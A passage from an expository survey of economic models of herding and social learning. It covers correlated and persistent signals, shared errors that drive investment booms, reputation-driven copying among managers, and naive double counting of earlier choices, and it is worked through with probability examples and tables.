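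Awaya and Krishna mostly describe the same signals as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next signal depend only on the current one. If H is true, a signal for H is followed by another signal for H with probability α, and a signal for L by another signal for L with probability β, where

α = c + (1 − c)p and β = c + (1 − c)(1 − p).

If L is true, α and β swap. When c is 0.77, α is 0.93 and β is 0.84. A correct signal is more likely to be repeated than a wrong one because a fresh signal is more likely to be correct than wrong.

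Each signal on its own is still right 70 percent of the time, whatever c is. Someone who decides without seeing others' choices does equally well at every level of persistence, so any change in the line's accuracy comes from how the signals are related.

### Repeats and switches

Awaya and Krishna measure persistence by the ratio γ = β/α. It equals (1 − p)/p, or 0.43, when signals are independent, and 1 when everyone gets the same signal. This ratio is also what an observer needs for weighing a repeated signal:

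- A signal for H that follows another signal for H has probability α in state H and β in state L, so it multiplies the odds of H by 1/γ. A signal for L that follows another signal for L multiplies them by γ.
- A signal for H that follows a signal for L has probability (1 − c)p in state H and (1 − c)(1 − p) in state L. It multiplies the odds of H by p/(1 − p), or 2.33. A switch in the other direction divides them by 2.33.

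A switch keeps the full weight of an independent signal because it can only come from a fresh source. The chance of a fresh source is the same in both states, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. A repeat carries less weight because an observer cannot tell whether it comes from a fresh source or is the old signal again.

Until a cascade starts, everyone follows their own signal, so each choice reveals the signal behind it. The same rule therefore determines how much weight to give the choice.

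| Chance of sharing the previous source | γ | Weight of a repeat | Weight of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.490 | 0.847 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.268 | 0.847 |
| 77% | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.847 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | (never happens) |

The weight of 0.268 in the third row equals the weight of a second adoption when people with tied evidence tossed a coin. The arithmetic is the same because, in both cases, half the time the second person would have agreed with the first whatever the truth was.

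When signals are independent, an observer who sees them directly can add them up in any order, but with persistence the order matters. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the observer sees one signal for L and two for H. If they arrive as L, H, H, the odds of H end at 1.67. If they arrive as H, L, H, the odds end at 3.5, because the two signals for H must then have come from different sources.

In a line that opens with L, each switch to L cancels the switch to H before it, so the effect of switches never builds up. An observer needs to know only the latest choice and how many more repeats there have been of one option than of the other.

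### The run that starts a cascade

If the first person chooses L, the odds of H fall from 1.5 to 0.643. If the second person then has a signal for H, the odds return to 1.5, so she follows her signal and chooses H.

If she also chooses L, persistence begins to matter. The next table gives the odds of H when everyone so far has chosen L, and the updated odds for the next person if her own signal favours H.

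| Opening choices of L | Public odds, independent signals | Next person with a signal for H | Public odds, γ = 0.9 | Next person with a signal for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 1.50 | 0.643 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.64 | 0.579 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.64 | 0.521 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.64 | 0.469 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.64 | 0.422 | 0.98 |

With independent signals, two opening choices of L start a cascade, and the third person ignores her signal. At γ = 0.9, it takes five opening choices of L. The third, fourth and fifth people still choose H if their signals favour it, and the sixth is the first to ignore hers. In general, a cascade on L needs n + 1 opening choices of L, where n is the smallest whole number for which 1.5 × γⁿ is below 1.

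The five choices are also weaker evidence for L than two choices based on independent signals. They leave the public belief in L at 70 percent, compared with 78 percent after the two.

If somebody breaks the run early enough, the evidence favours her choice. After four choices of L and one of H at γ = 0.9, the odds of H are 1.09, so the single H outweighs the four Ls. The overturning principle applies here too. Her signal doesn't need to be unusually strong, because the four earlier choices probably rest on only one or two sources.

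A run of H can also start a cascade after an opening L. This takes two choices of H in a row when signals are independent and six when γ = 0.9. A cascade can also start without an unbroken run. At γ = 0.9, a line that opened with L enters a cascade as soon as repeats of L outnumber repeats of H by four, or repeats of H outnumber repeats of L by five.

Such a cascade lasts even though the hundredth person's source is almost certainly different from the fifth person's. An agreeing signal would give her more information than it would have given the sixth person, but it would not change her choice. A contrary signal means that the source has changed at least once since the cascade began. Its weight is 0.847 whether that happened one place ago or ninety, so no one later in the cascade has more reason to break it than the sixth person had.

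### If the first person chooses H

If the first person chooses H, a cascade starts immediately at any level of persistence. That choice raises the odds of H from 1.5 to 3.5. If the second person's signal favors L, it divides the odds by 2.33, which brings them back to 1.5, so she still chooses H.

Persistence cannot delay this cascade because only a switch could stop it, and a switch always has the same weight. The contrary signal exactly cancels the opening H, so the initial lean towards H determines the choice, as the lean towards A did in the restaurant line. When the opening choice is L, the lean works against a cascade, and it takes repeats to overcome it, which persistence makes weaker.

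### How often the line is wrong

In the example, 54 percent of lines start with H. These lines are wrong 22.2 percent of the time at every level of persistence, so persistence can change the error rate only in the other 46 percent.

An opening L leaves the public belief in H at 39.1 percent. The line then ends in a cascade on one option or the other. Since the public belief cannot be expected to rise or fall on average, its final values must also average 39.1 percent. This gives

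chance of a cascade on H = (b − b_L) / (b_H − b_L),

where b is 39.1 percent, b_H is the public belief in H when a cascade on H starts, and b_L is the public belief in H when a cascade on L starts. With independent signals, b_H is 77.8 percent and b_L is 21.6 percent. So 31 percent of these lines end on H, and 21.8 percent of them end on the wrong option. At γ = 0.9 the cascades start on weaker evidence, with b_H at 71.8 percent and b_L at 29.7 percent, and 29.3 percent of these lines go wrong. Across all lines, including those that open with H, the chance of a wrong herd is 22.0 percent with independent signals and 25.5 percent at γ = 0.9.

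Between these two levels, more persistence can raise or lower the chance of a wrong herd. As long as the required runs stay the same length, more persistence makes each repeat weaker evidence, so cascades start on weaker evidence and mistakes become more common. Once a repeat becomes so weak that the old run is no longer enough, people must wait for one more choice. The cascade then starts on stronger evidence, and the chance of a mistake drops suddenly.

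| Chance of sharing the previous source | γ | Opening choices of L needed | Choices of H needed after an opening L | Chance of a wrong herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 22.0% |
| 29% | 0.64 | 2 | 2 | 25.5% |
| 32% | 0.66 | 2 | 3 | 25.0% |
| 34% | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 22.4% |
| 56% | 0.80 | 3 | 3 | 25.4% |
| 60% | 0.82 | 4 | 4 | 24.1% |
| 77% | 0.90 | 5 | 6 | 25.5% |
| 100% | 1 | – | – | 30.0% |

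The largest drop comes when people share a source exactly one-third of the time. Just below that level, a third person who has seen two choices of L and has a signal for H puts the odds of H slightly below 1 and chooses L. Just above it, she puts the odds slightly above 1 and chooses H. Her own chance of choosing correctly is practically the same either way, but when she follows her signal, everyone behind her learns what it was. A gain arose for the same reason in the original model when people with tied evidence followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin.

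Awaya and Krishna proved that this pattern holds generally. The chance of a wrong herd rises between the drops, and there are infinitely many drops as γ approaches 1. The drops shrink, but so slowly that their sizes add up to infinity. Even so, the chance of a wrong herd in the example stays between 22 and 26 percent for every γ below 1.

The chance of a wrong herd jumps to 30 percent at γ = 1, because everyone then has the same signal and no one can know more than the first person, who is wrong 30 percent of the time. If sources change even occasionally, people who follow an opening L keep using their own signals for so long that at least one of them is likely to have a signal from a second source. The chance of a wrong herd therefore approaches only 25.8 percent as c approaches 100 percent.

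### When some persistence is better than none

In this example, no level of persistence does better than independence, although sharing a source a third of the time comes close. Awaya and Krishna showed that some persistence does better than independence whenever a signal's precision is only slightly higher than the initial probability of H.

For example, that probability could stay at 0.6 while the precision falls to 0.61. If signals are independent, a third person who has seen two choices of L and has a signal for H puts the odds of H at 0.96, just low enough for her to ignore her signal. If people share a source about 5 percent of the time, the second L is slightly weaker evidence, so the odds reach 1 and she follows her signal. The chance of a wrong herd falls from 32.4 to 30.1 percent.

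A small amount of resemblance does little harm here and adds one more informative choice to the line. When precision is 0.7, adding that choice does more harm, because signals must resemble each other much more before the third person will use hers. With an initial probability of 0.6, resemblance can help only if precision is below about 0.66.

A planner who could make sources overlap could presumably also hide the first few choices, which helps far more, so this gain is not a reason to create overlap. The result is more useful for comparing two markets. Even when each investor is equally well informed in both, the market with more overlap between sources does not necessarily have more wrong herds.

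### More similar signals, less similar choices

Persistence has an equally uneven effect on how often people choose differently from those before them. The third person in the main example, with a precision of 0.7, illustrates this.

| Chance of sharing the previous source | Third signal differs from second signal | Third choice differs from second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 9.7% |
| Just under one-third | 28% | 4.3% |
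| One-third | 28% | 13.3% |

At one-third, the third person's signal is much more likely to match the second person's than it would be if signals were independent, but her choice is less likely to match the second person's choice. This is because, with persistence, she still uses her own signal after two choices of L, and it sometimes differs from the second person's, whereas she would ignore it if signals were independent.

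Awaya and Krishna proved that a small rise in persistence makes neighbours' choices less alike whenever it lengthens the required run. The rise makes the signals only slightly more alike, but it makes a whole group of people start responding to their own signals. When a small rise doesn't lengthen the run, it makes neighbours' choices more alike, as one would expect.

They connect the result with banking. If all banks hold much the same assets, one shock can bring them all down, and regulators worry about this even when each portfolio is sensible for the bank that holds it. In this model, banks' portfolios could diverge for a while as banks increasingly rely on the same forecasts, because each bank knows that the others' agreement means less. A regulator might expect the portfolios to converge. Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, also found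 that independent signals can bring people closer to common beliefs than correlated ones do. They studied a different setting, in which people receive private signals repeatedly and nobody copies anyone.

The effect can go the other way when people care about looking competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that investment managers copy one another because good managers tend to receive similar signals, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague risks looking like a bad one. They thought such herding required correlated signals, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally occurs with independent signals too, and that correlation strengthens it. In Graham's model, from *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999), analysts also herd more when their informative signals are positively correlated, and his data on newsletters fit the model.

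In the reputation models, a person gains by agreeing with others, and the gain is larger when their information is correlated. In Awaya and Krishna's model, a person gains nothing from agreement itself, and a run of matching choices is weaker evidence when each person's information resembles that of the person before. To predict how a new common source will affect a group of analysts, one has to know whether they care more about agreeing with others or about being right.

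### Almost any history can be rational

If signals are independent and everyone reasons correctly, ten people in the example cannot all choose L and be followed by an eleventh who chooses H. Everyone may choose H, or the choices may start with L and alternate for a while, but once two people in a row make the same choice, everyone after them makes it too. An economist who assumed independence would have to conclude that the eleventh person was irrational, or at least that she wanted something else.

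Suppose people share the previous person's source 90 percent of the time, so that γ is 0.96. After ten choices of L, the public belief in L is only 69 percent. The ten choices come, on average, from about one and a half separate sources. A person with a signal for H then puts the odds of H at 1.03 to 1, so she is right to choose H. In this case, about 31 percent of lines open with ten choices of L, and the next person chooses H in 4 percent of those lines.

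The same reasoning covers every other history that opens with L. If γ is close enough to 1, no cascade can start within the first, say, fifty choices, so everyone is still following her own signal. Any sequence of signals has some chance of occurring, and it produces the matching sequence of choices. The only finite histories that cannot occur at any degree of persistence are those in which somebody chooses L after an opening H.

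So whether a contrarian is irrational depends on how closely people's information was related, as well as on how many people she disagreed with. If γ were known to be 0.9, the eleventh person's choice of H would be a mistake, because a cascade would have started after the fifth L. Her choice can also be defended by assuming signals of unbounded strength, but then the ten choices of L are strong evidence and she must have had something even stronger. When people's information is related, her choice can be rational even though her signal is no stronger than anyone else's.

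This flexibility also makes the theory hard to refute with any single history, since it allows nearly all of them. But a choice that is possible under the theory may still be very unlikely. For example, ten choices that alternate between L and H have a probability of about one in 2,450 if signals are independent. They are also possible if people share a source 90 percent of the time, but each of the nine switches then needs a fresh source, so the probability is a billion times smaller. An observer who sees many lines can use such differences to estimate the persistence γ. Long runs that end suddenly suggest a high γ, and frequent alternation suggests a low one. With that estimate, the observer can again say that a particular choice was probably a mistake.

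### What the results depend on

The drops in the chance of a wrong herd depend on having only two possible signals. Each person either follows her signal or ignores it, so a tiny change in persistence can turn a completely uninformative choice into a completely informative one. If signals varied smoothly in strength, a small change in persistence would usually move the cutoff between the options only a little, so such jumps would be unlikely. Awaya and Krishna did not study that case. An observer would also find it harder to keep track of the signals, because a choice would no longer reveal the chooser's signal, which affects what the next person is likely to see.

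In the two-signal setting, accuracy has a simpler effect than persistence. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2025) shows that when signals are independent and there are two signals and two options, more informative signals leave nobody in the line worse off, apart from exceptional cases that involve ties. With more signals or options, more informative signals can make some people worse off. Even with a simple signal, the result can fail if people choose when to act. In the model in *Social Learning in Continuous Time* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006), better signals can make a wrong cascade more likely if people have no strong initial lean.

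The form of the correlation matters too. In this model, each person's source is linked only to the previous person's, and the link is equally likely to hold whether the signal is right or wrong. If false rumours spread further than true ones, a repeat would deserve a different weight, and a switch would no longer be worth exactly as much as an independent signal. The model also leaves out errors common to everyone, because every source is eventually replaced if c is below 1, and it doesn't cover links between separate lines of people. Awaya and Krishna mention a 2021 model by Wu in which two lines face related questions and everyone can watch both. Although signals are independent in Wu's model, the additional information can make a wrong herd more likely.

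Finally, the model assumes that everybody knows γ. This is a strong assumption, because a small difference in the odds can determine whether someone should use her signal. At γ = 0.9, a signal for H raises the odds of H to 1.09 for the fifth person, so she should use it, but only to 0.98 for the sixth, so she can ignore it. Someone who believes signals are independent will stop using hers after two choices of L, when she should have waited for five.

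If people have no idea how their sources are related, they may do best to rely on only one. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) looked for the rule with the best guaranteed result over every possible correlation. With two states and two options, that rule is to use only the single best source. In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Doctors know how often each disease causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. Going by the cough alone guarantees an average of 8.5, and going by the fever alone guarantees 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. This standard is very cautious because it covers the worst correlation even if that correlation is implausible, and someone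 with a rough idea of γ can do better.

People may also be unsure whether their common source of information is any good. *Learning about informativeness* (Huang, 2024) considers a case in which either everyone's signals are informative or everyone's are pure noise, and an outsider tries to find out which by watching the choices. Suppose informative signals are normally distributed around +1 or −1, depending on the state, with a variance of 1, and noise is normally distributed around 0. If the noise has a variance above 1, it keeps producing signals extreme enough to break any run of identical choices, so choices never settle and the outsider eventually realises that the signals are noise. If its variance is below 1, such signals are too rare, so people can settle on one option for good and the outsider may never discover that they were following noise.

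## What if everyone's information shares the same error?

In Awaya and Krishna's model, new sources keep replacing old ones, so a long line of people eventually draws on many sources. But people can also rely on a single source that is never replaced, and share any error in it. Suppose ten diners go to restaurant A. The first may have had a tip, and the other nine followed her. Or all ten may have chosen without seeing each other, after reading the same review by a critic who came on an unusually good night.

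An observer who knows the order can correct for copying by giving the first choice full weight and the later ones little or none. If she could also read the tips that the other nine diners set aside, she would have nine new pieces of evidence. But if all ten diners relied on the same review, the order doesn't help her, because they would have made the same choices in any order. Reading their private signals wouldn't help either, since each diner's signal is that same review.

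### How many independent signals a crowd is worth

Most cases lie between ten separate tips and one review. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, write each person's signal as a sum:

signal = truth + shared error + personal error

Let σ² be the variance of the total error, and suppose the shared part accounts for a fraction r of it. The errors of any two people then have a correlation of r. If an observer averages n signals, the personal errors partly cancel but the shared error stays:

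variance of the average's error = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The average of k independent signals has an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent signals that the n signals are worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.2, ten signals are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. As n grows, k approaches 1/r, so no number of signals is worth more than five independent ones, and the first four are already worth half of that.

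The last column of the table assumes that the truth is +1 or −1, that errors are normally distributed, and that one signal alone is right 70 percent of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 10 signals | Worth of 100 signals | Most that any number can be worth | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 99% |
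| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 77% |

A small correlation between people's errors hardly matters in a group of ten, but it removes half the evidence in a group of a hundred. The limits also apply to people who choose in turn, because their choices can't contain more information than the signals they are based on. If the signals are normally distributed and independent, people in a long line eventually choose correctly, but with a correlation of 0.2 they can't be right more than 88 percent of the time, even if everyone sees every earlier signal.

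### One voice from a separate source

If the errors are normally distributed and any two have correlation r, the combined log-odds from n signals are the sum of their individual log-odds divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. Suppose ten people report signals for H, each of which alone would make someone 70 percent sure, which is log-odds of 0.847. If the errors were independent, the total would be 8.47, or odds of about 4,800 to 1. At r = 0.2, the total is 3.03, or about 21 to 1.

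Now someone with a separate source, who has seen none of the ten reports, chooses L. If her signal has a precision of 0.7, her choice subtracts the full 0.847 from the total. It would take another 33 reports for H from people who share the error to offset her choice. If a second person with another separate source also chooses L, no number of such reports can offset both choices, because reports of this strength can never bring the total above 4.24.

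An observer's own signal also deserves less weight if it contains the shared error. The next table shows how much an eleventh signal, as strong as the others, changes the log-odds.

| Eleventh signal | From a separate source | Shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| Favours H, like the other ten | +0.85 | +0.08 |
| Favours L | −0.85 | −0.48 |

If L were true, the ten reports would probably be due to a shared error towards H, and the observer's own signal would contain that error too. She should therefore expect her signal to favour H whichever state is true. If it does, she learns almost nothing from it, but a signal for L is unexpected and keeps more than half its usual weight.

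### When a split is better evidence than unanimity

The formula assumes normally distributed errors. With other kinds of error, the same correlation can have very different effects. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that ten people all rely on one article, and otherwise each has their own source. Every source is right 70 percent of the time. The correlation between any two people's errors is again 0.2.

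If all ten favour H, the odds of H are only 2.7 to 1, because in about 90 percent of unanimous groups everyone has read the same article. If nine favour H and one favours L, they can't all have read the same article, so their signals are independent and the lead of eight gives odds of almost 880 to 1. An observer who suspects a common source should therefore want to know whether anyone disagreed.

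### People who decide when they feel ready

The order of decisions sometimes shows who is more likely to have been misled by shared evidence. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models people who gather observations one at a time, each deciding once the evidence for one option reaches a fixed level. At each step, there is some chance that everyone makes the same observation; otherwise, each person makes a separate one. Nobody sees what anyone else decides.

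A person's place in the order does not predict accuracy if the observations are all separate or all shared. When only some are shared, the first person to decide is less accurate than someone deciding alone, and early deciders are less accurate than late ones by as much as 20 percent. The gap arises because the others are still undecided when the first person chooses. They have seen the same shared observations, so their private ones have probably pointed the other way, which suggests that the shared observations were misleading. The first decider's accuracy is lowest when about half of the observations are shared, and it is lower still in larger groups.

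Everyone in this model feels equally confident when deciding, but an observer who knows the order should trust later decisions more. Taking a majority of the early decisions helps only modestly. Stickler and colleagues suggest weighting each decision by its place in the order instead.

### Booms built on a shared error

In most herding models, a crowd goes wrong because the first few people happened to have misleading signals. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel study investment booms in which a shared error misleads everyone. A new technology arrives that may be better or worse than the old one. Each entrepreneur in a very large population gets one private signal about it, and all the signals contain the same error, perhaps from a widely advertised benchmark test. In each period, entrepreneurs choose whether to use the technology and then see how many others did. Some entrepreneurs choose at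 random, which adds noise to the total.

In the simplest version, the technology may be good, bad with no shared error, or bad with a shared error that makes it look almost good. The last case is a false positive. When Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fitted the model to the American technology boom of the 1990s, they gave these cases starting probabilities of 20, 65 and 15 percent.

Suppose that heavy early adoption rules out the second case but can't separate the other two. The probability that the technology is good then rises from 20 percent to 20/35, or 57 percent. People whose own signals were less favourable now adopt as well, and adoption grows. But if the case is a false positive, adoption keeps falling slightly short of what a good technology would have produced, so the probability of a false positive rises faster than the probability that the technology is good. Eventually, even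 without bad news, the least optimistic entrepreneurs give up the technology. Others can infer more about the signals from the lower total, and adoption collapses.

In one simulation, adoption among entrepreneurs peaks at about 35 percent. With a larger shared error, almost all of them adopt. Total adoption then barely depends on their signals, so the mistaken belief can last a long time. When the entrepreneurs can't learn from one another's adoption, no boom develops, even though their signals contain the same error.

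Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel also let the shared error take any size, drawn from a normal distribution. An error of 1.5 standard deviations causes no boom, while one of 2.4 causes a boom that turns into a crash after about twelve periods. Rational people allow for errors of ordinary size, so only rare, large ones can fool them. The model can therefore explain only infrequent booms.

How people discover the mistake depends on which errors are possible. If there are only three cases, each produces a different level of adoption, so people can tell them apart with a long enough record. If the error can have any size, people can learn at most the sum of the technology's quality and the error from adoption. To separate the two, they need other evidence, which in the model comes from public reports about the technology, each with a new error.

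Total adoption is most informative when people are divided, so a planner who wanted people to learn the truth sooner would encourage adoption at the start, when only about 10 percent of entrepreneurs adopt, and discourage it during the boom.

In the fitted model's recession, output falls about 2 percent from peak to trough, compared with about 3 percent in the data. This shows that the mechanism could cause a downturn of roughly the right size, but is weak evidence that it did. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel had no data from which to set the size of the shared error, and they chose a large one, equal to 95 percent of the gap between a good technology and a bad one.

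### Can a crowd discover that its source is worthless?

A common source may also be pure noise. An outsider who could see people's signals would eventually find this out, but in Huang's model from the previous section, an outsider who sees only their choices may not.

The two options are equally likely to be right at the start. Everyone acts as if the signals were informative, because if the signals are noise, either choice is as good as the other. As a run of identical choices grows, people therefore require a stronger contrary signal to break it, even when the run carries no information.

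Suppose informative signals have a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of τ². By the earlier formula for normal signals, the chance that noise leads the next person to break a run of t choices falls roughly like 1/t^(1/τ²). If τ² is 2, the chance falls like 1/√t, and the chances add up to infinity, so somebody always breaks the run. If τ² is one-half, the chance falls like 1/t², and the sum is finite, so a run can last forever. Huang proved that a run can also last forever when the two variances are equal, so the outsider may not find out in that case either.

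She also simulated the outsider's belief over 1,000 lines in which the signals were noise. Informative signals would have had a variance of 2. When the noise had a variance of 3, the average belief that the source was informative fell to about 30 percent after 60 people. With a variance of 1, it levelled off at around 48 percent after about 20.

In this model, everyone eventually makes the right choice when the source is informative, but an outsider who can't rule out noise never becomes certain that choice is right. Huang (2024), in *Essays on Rational Social Learning*, gives an extreme example in which noise always falls within a narrow range around zero. If the range is −0.1 to 0.1, about 95 percent of people with informative signals get one outside it and know at once that the source is informative. The outsider can't tell this from their choices and remains unsure.

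A worthless source can go undetected, even if its noise includes many extreme signals, when one option is more likely to be right at the start. People who suspect that the source is worthless then have a reason to choose that option whatever their signals, so their choices stop revealing anything about the source. Huang showed that certain learning fails whenever the starting belief favors one option. The outsider can still become very accurate, though, if the starting belief is close to even and the noise has fatter tails.

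### Two lines with related questions

Separate crowds can also come to share an error by watching each other. A case simpler than Wu's model of two lines, which Awaya and Krishna describe, shows how seeing a second line can make a wrong herd more likely. Suppose line A follows the two-signal model, with a precision of 0.7 and coin tosses at ties, and is already in a cascade of adoption. The probability that adopting is right there is 75.3 percent. Line B is about to start on a question that has the same answer with probability 95 percent. For the first person in line B, the probability that adopting is right is

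0.95 × 0.753 + 0.05 × 0.247 = 0.728.

This is above 70 percent, so she adopts regardless of her own signal, and so does everyone behind her. Line B is right 72.8 percent of the time, but its members would eventually have been right 75.3 percent of the time if they had not seen line A. The same loss occurs whenever the chance that the answers match is between 89.5 and 100 percent.

B's choices contain no evidence of their own, though someone who later compares the two lines may think that B confirms A. The shared error here comes from copying, so an observer can correct for it if they know which line came first and what its followers could see.

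### Managers who don't want to be wrong alone

In Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputation, two investment managers choose in turn whether to invest. As Awaya and Krishna summarise it, each manager's signal may be informative or pure noise, and nobody knows which. Informative signals are perfectly correlated, while noisy ones are independent. The second manager wants to appear to have an informative signal, and in equilibrium he copies the first manager's choice whatever his own signal is.

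For example, suppose half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and an unskilled manager's is right 50 percent of the time. Employers assume both managers follow their signals, and they later learn which choice was right. The table gives the probability they then assign to the second manager being skilled.

| Result | Skilled managers get the same signal | Skilled managers get separate signals |
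|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65% | 62% |
| Only the second right | 53% | 62% |
| Both wrong | 46% | 29% |
| Only the second wrong | 13% | 29% |

If skilled managers get the same signal, a mistake does a lot of harm to a manager's reputation when no one else makes it but little when another manager does too, because two skilled managers would have made the same mistake.

Suppose the first manager invests and the second has an unfavourable signal. If investing and declining were equally likely to be right at the start, the two signals cancel. The second manager can expect employers to put his chance of being skilled at 56 percent on average if he copies the first, but only 33 percent if he declines. If employers expect him to copy, they learn nothing about his skill when he does, but declining would still reveal that his signal disagreed. He therefore keeps copying, and his choice has no weight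 as evidence.

If skilled managers get separate signals, the second manager expects 45 percent either way and has no reason to copy. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's view that such herding needs correlated signals. But the example also supports Ottaviani and Sørensen's reply, because the tie disappears once one choice is more likely to be right. If investing had a 55 percent chance of being right at the start, the second manager would expect 47 percent by copying and 43 percent by declining, so he would copy even with separate signals. Correlation makes the incentive to copy much stronger, raising the gap from 3 points to 25.

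With separate signals, the manager in this example copies only when investing is more likely to be right, but correlation can make him copy even when it isn't. Suppose investing had only a 45 percent chance of being right at the start. The two signals cancel, so declining is still the better choice, and with separate signals he declines. If skilled managers get the same signal, he can expect 55 percent by investing and 35 percent by declining, so he joins an investment that he thinks will probably fail.

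## What happens when followers count repeated information as new?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people allow for copying when they weigh earlier choices. But someone who sees ten full tables in a restaurant may count them as ten separate recommendations. Treating earlier choices as separate evidence when they partly copy one another is called redundancy neglect. It can make people certain of a wrong option, whereas careful reasoners who herd on one remain unsure of it.

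### Taking every choice at face value

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, modelled an extreme form of this mistake. A naive follower understands that earlier people had private signals but overlooks that they also learned from the people before them. She therefore treats each choice as if it were based only on the chooser's own signal. Eyster and Rabin attribute this to inattention rather than to a belief that others are incapable of learning from earlier choices.

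In the two-signal model, naive and rational people make the same choices if those with evenly balanced evidence follow their own signals, but their beliefs differ greatly. After ten adoptions with signals of 70 percent precision, a rational observer counts two favourable signals and is 84 percent sure that the product is good. A naive observer counts ten and puts the odds that it is good at about 4,800 to 1. The naive cascade is therefore much less fragile. A public report against the product could end the rational cascade with a precision of 70 percent, but would need 99.95 percent to end the naive one, and more with every further adoption.

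When choices convey more than a yes or a no, naive people also choose differently. Suppose signals can have any strength, the states H and L are equally likely at first, and each person announces how probable she thinks H is. Let s₁ be the log-odds of the first person's signal and a₁ the log-odds she announces, and so on down the line. A rational person just adds her signal to the latest announcement. A naive person adds hers to all the announcements:

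- a₁ = s₁
- a₂ = a₁ + s₂ = s₁ + s₂
- a₃ = a₁ + a₂ + s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃
- a₄ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + s₄ = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄
- a₅ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + s₅ = 8s₁ + 4s₂ + 2s₃ + s₄ + s₅

The first signal counts 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times in the first five announcements, while in a rational line it counts once in each. In general, person t counts person j's signal 2^(t−1−j) times if j came earlier. From the second person on, the first signal weighs as much as all the others combined.

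Suppose every signal in one line happens to be as strong as a tip with a precision of 0.7. The first two signals favour L and the rest favour H.

| Person | Signal favours | Belief in H, rational line | Belief in H, naive line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | L | 30% | 30% |
| Second | L | 16% | 16% |
| Third | H | 30% | 16% |
| Fourth | H | 50% | 3% |
| Fifth | H | 70% | 0.1% |
| Sixth | H | 84% | 0.0001% |

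By the sixth person, four of the six signals favour H, yet the people in the naive line are almost certain of L, and no number of further signals of this strength would change their minds.

A naive person starts double counting when she can see two or more people. If she can see only the person in front, she misunderstands where that person's belief came from, but she adds her own signal to it, just as a rational person would.

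### Certain and wrong

In this setting, rational people who choose in order always learn the true state. Eyster and Rabin proved that naive people, who count repeated information as new, have a nonzero chance of becoming certain of the wrong state.

The earlier example, in which signals have density 2s in state H and 2 − 2s in state L, shows why. If L is true, the average signal lowers the log-odds of H by 1. Suppose misleading early signals have brought the public log-odds to 2.3, or 10 to 1 in favour of H, and the next three signals are average. In a rational line, the log-odds fall to 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7, so the mistake is corrected after three people. In a naive line, each new announcement repeats the whole public total, and followers add it to the total they already had, so the log-odds double before the new signal is included. They rise to 3.6, 6.2 and 11.4, or about 90,000 to 1 in favour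 of the wrong state. An extreme signal could still turn the line around, but the strength required roughly doubles with each person, and such signals soon become too rare to matter.

Eyster and Rabin simulated lines with these signals and recorded what the tenth person believed.

| Tenth person's belief in the true state | Rational lines | Naive lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.2% | 11% |
| Between 5% and 95% | 6% | 0.3% |
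| Above 95% | 94% | 89% |

About 11 percent of the naive lines end up certain of the wrong state. If the two states are equally likely at first, a rational person has at most a 1 in 99 chance of being at least 99 percent sure of the wrong one, whatever she can see. Naive beliefs always end in certainty about one state or the other. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found and closed a gap in the original proof of this result without changing the result.

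When a naive crowd stays only moderately confident in an option, this suggests that the evidence is against that option. Suppose four naive people in a row all say that H is 90 percent likely. The first had a signal that made the odds 9 to 1 for H, and the second had a neutral signal. The third counted their two announcements as separate evidence, which gave her odds of 81 to 1 for H. She still said only 90 percent, so her own signal must have been 9 to 1 against H. The fourth started from 729 to 1, so his signal must have been 81 to 1 against H. The four signals combined favour L by 81 to 1.

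Watching others can leave naive people worse off than knowing nothing. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, and each person's loss is the fourth power of the distance between their announcement and the truth. Far down a line of naive people, the average loss is about 1/9, because people there end up certain of the wrong answer about one time in nine. Someone who always announced 50 percent would lose only 1/16. Rational people are never worse off on average for observing others.

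More private information does not necessarily help. Eyster and Rabin also considered three naive people who take turns forever and get a new private signal each time. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but they can all become certain of something false. Each avoids some of the double counting because she remembers her own past announcements, but the weight of an early signal still grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each turn.

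### When older choices should count against an option

When people choose at the same time, an observer can't rely only on the latest announcement, because no single announcement contains all the evidence. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) shows that a rational observer must then give some older choices negative weight.

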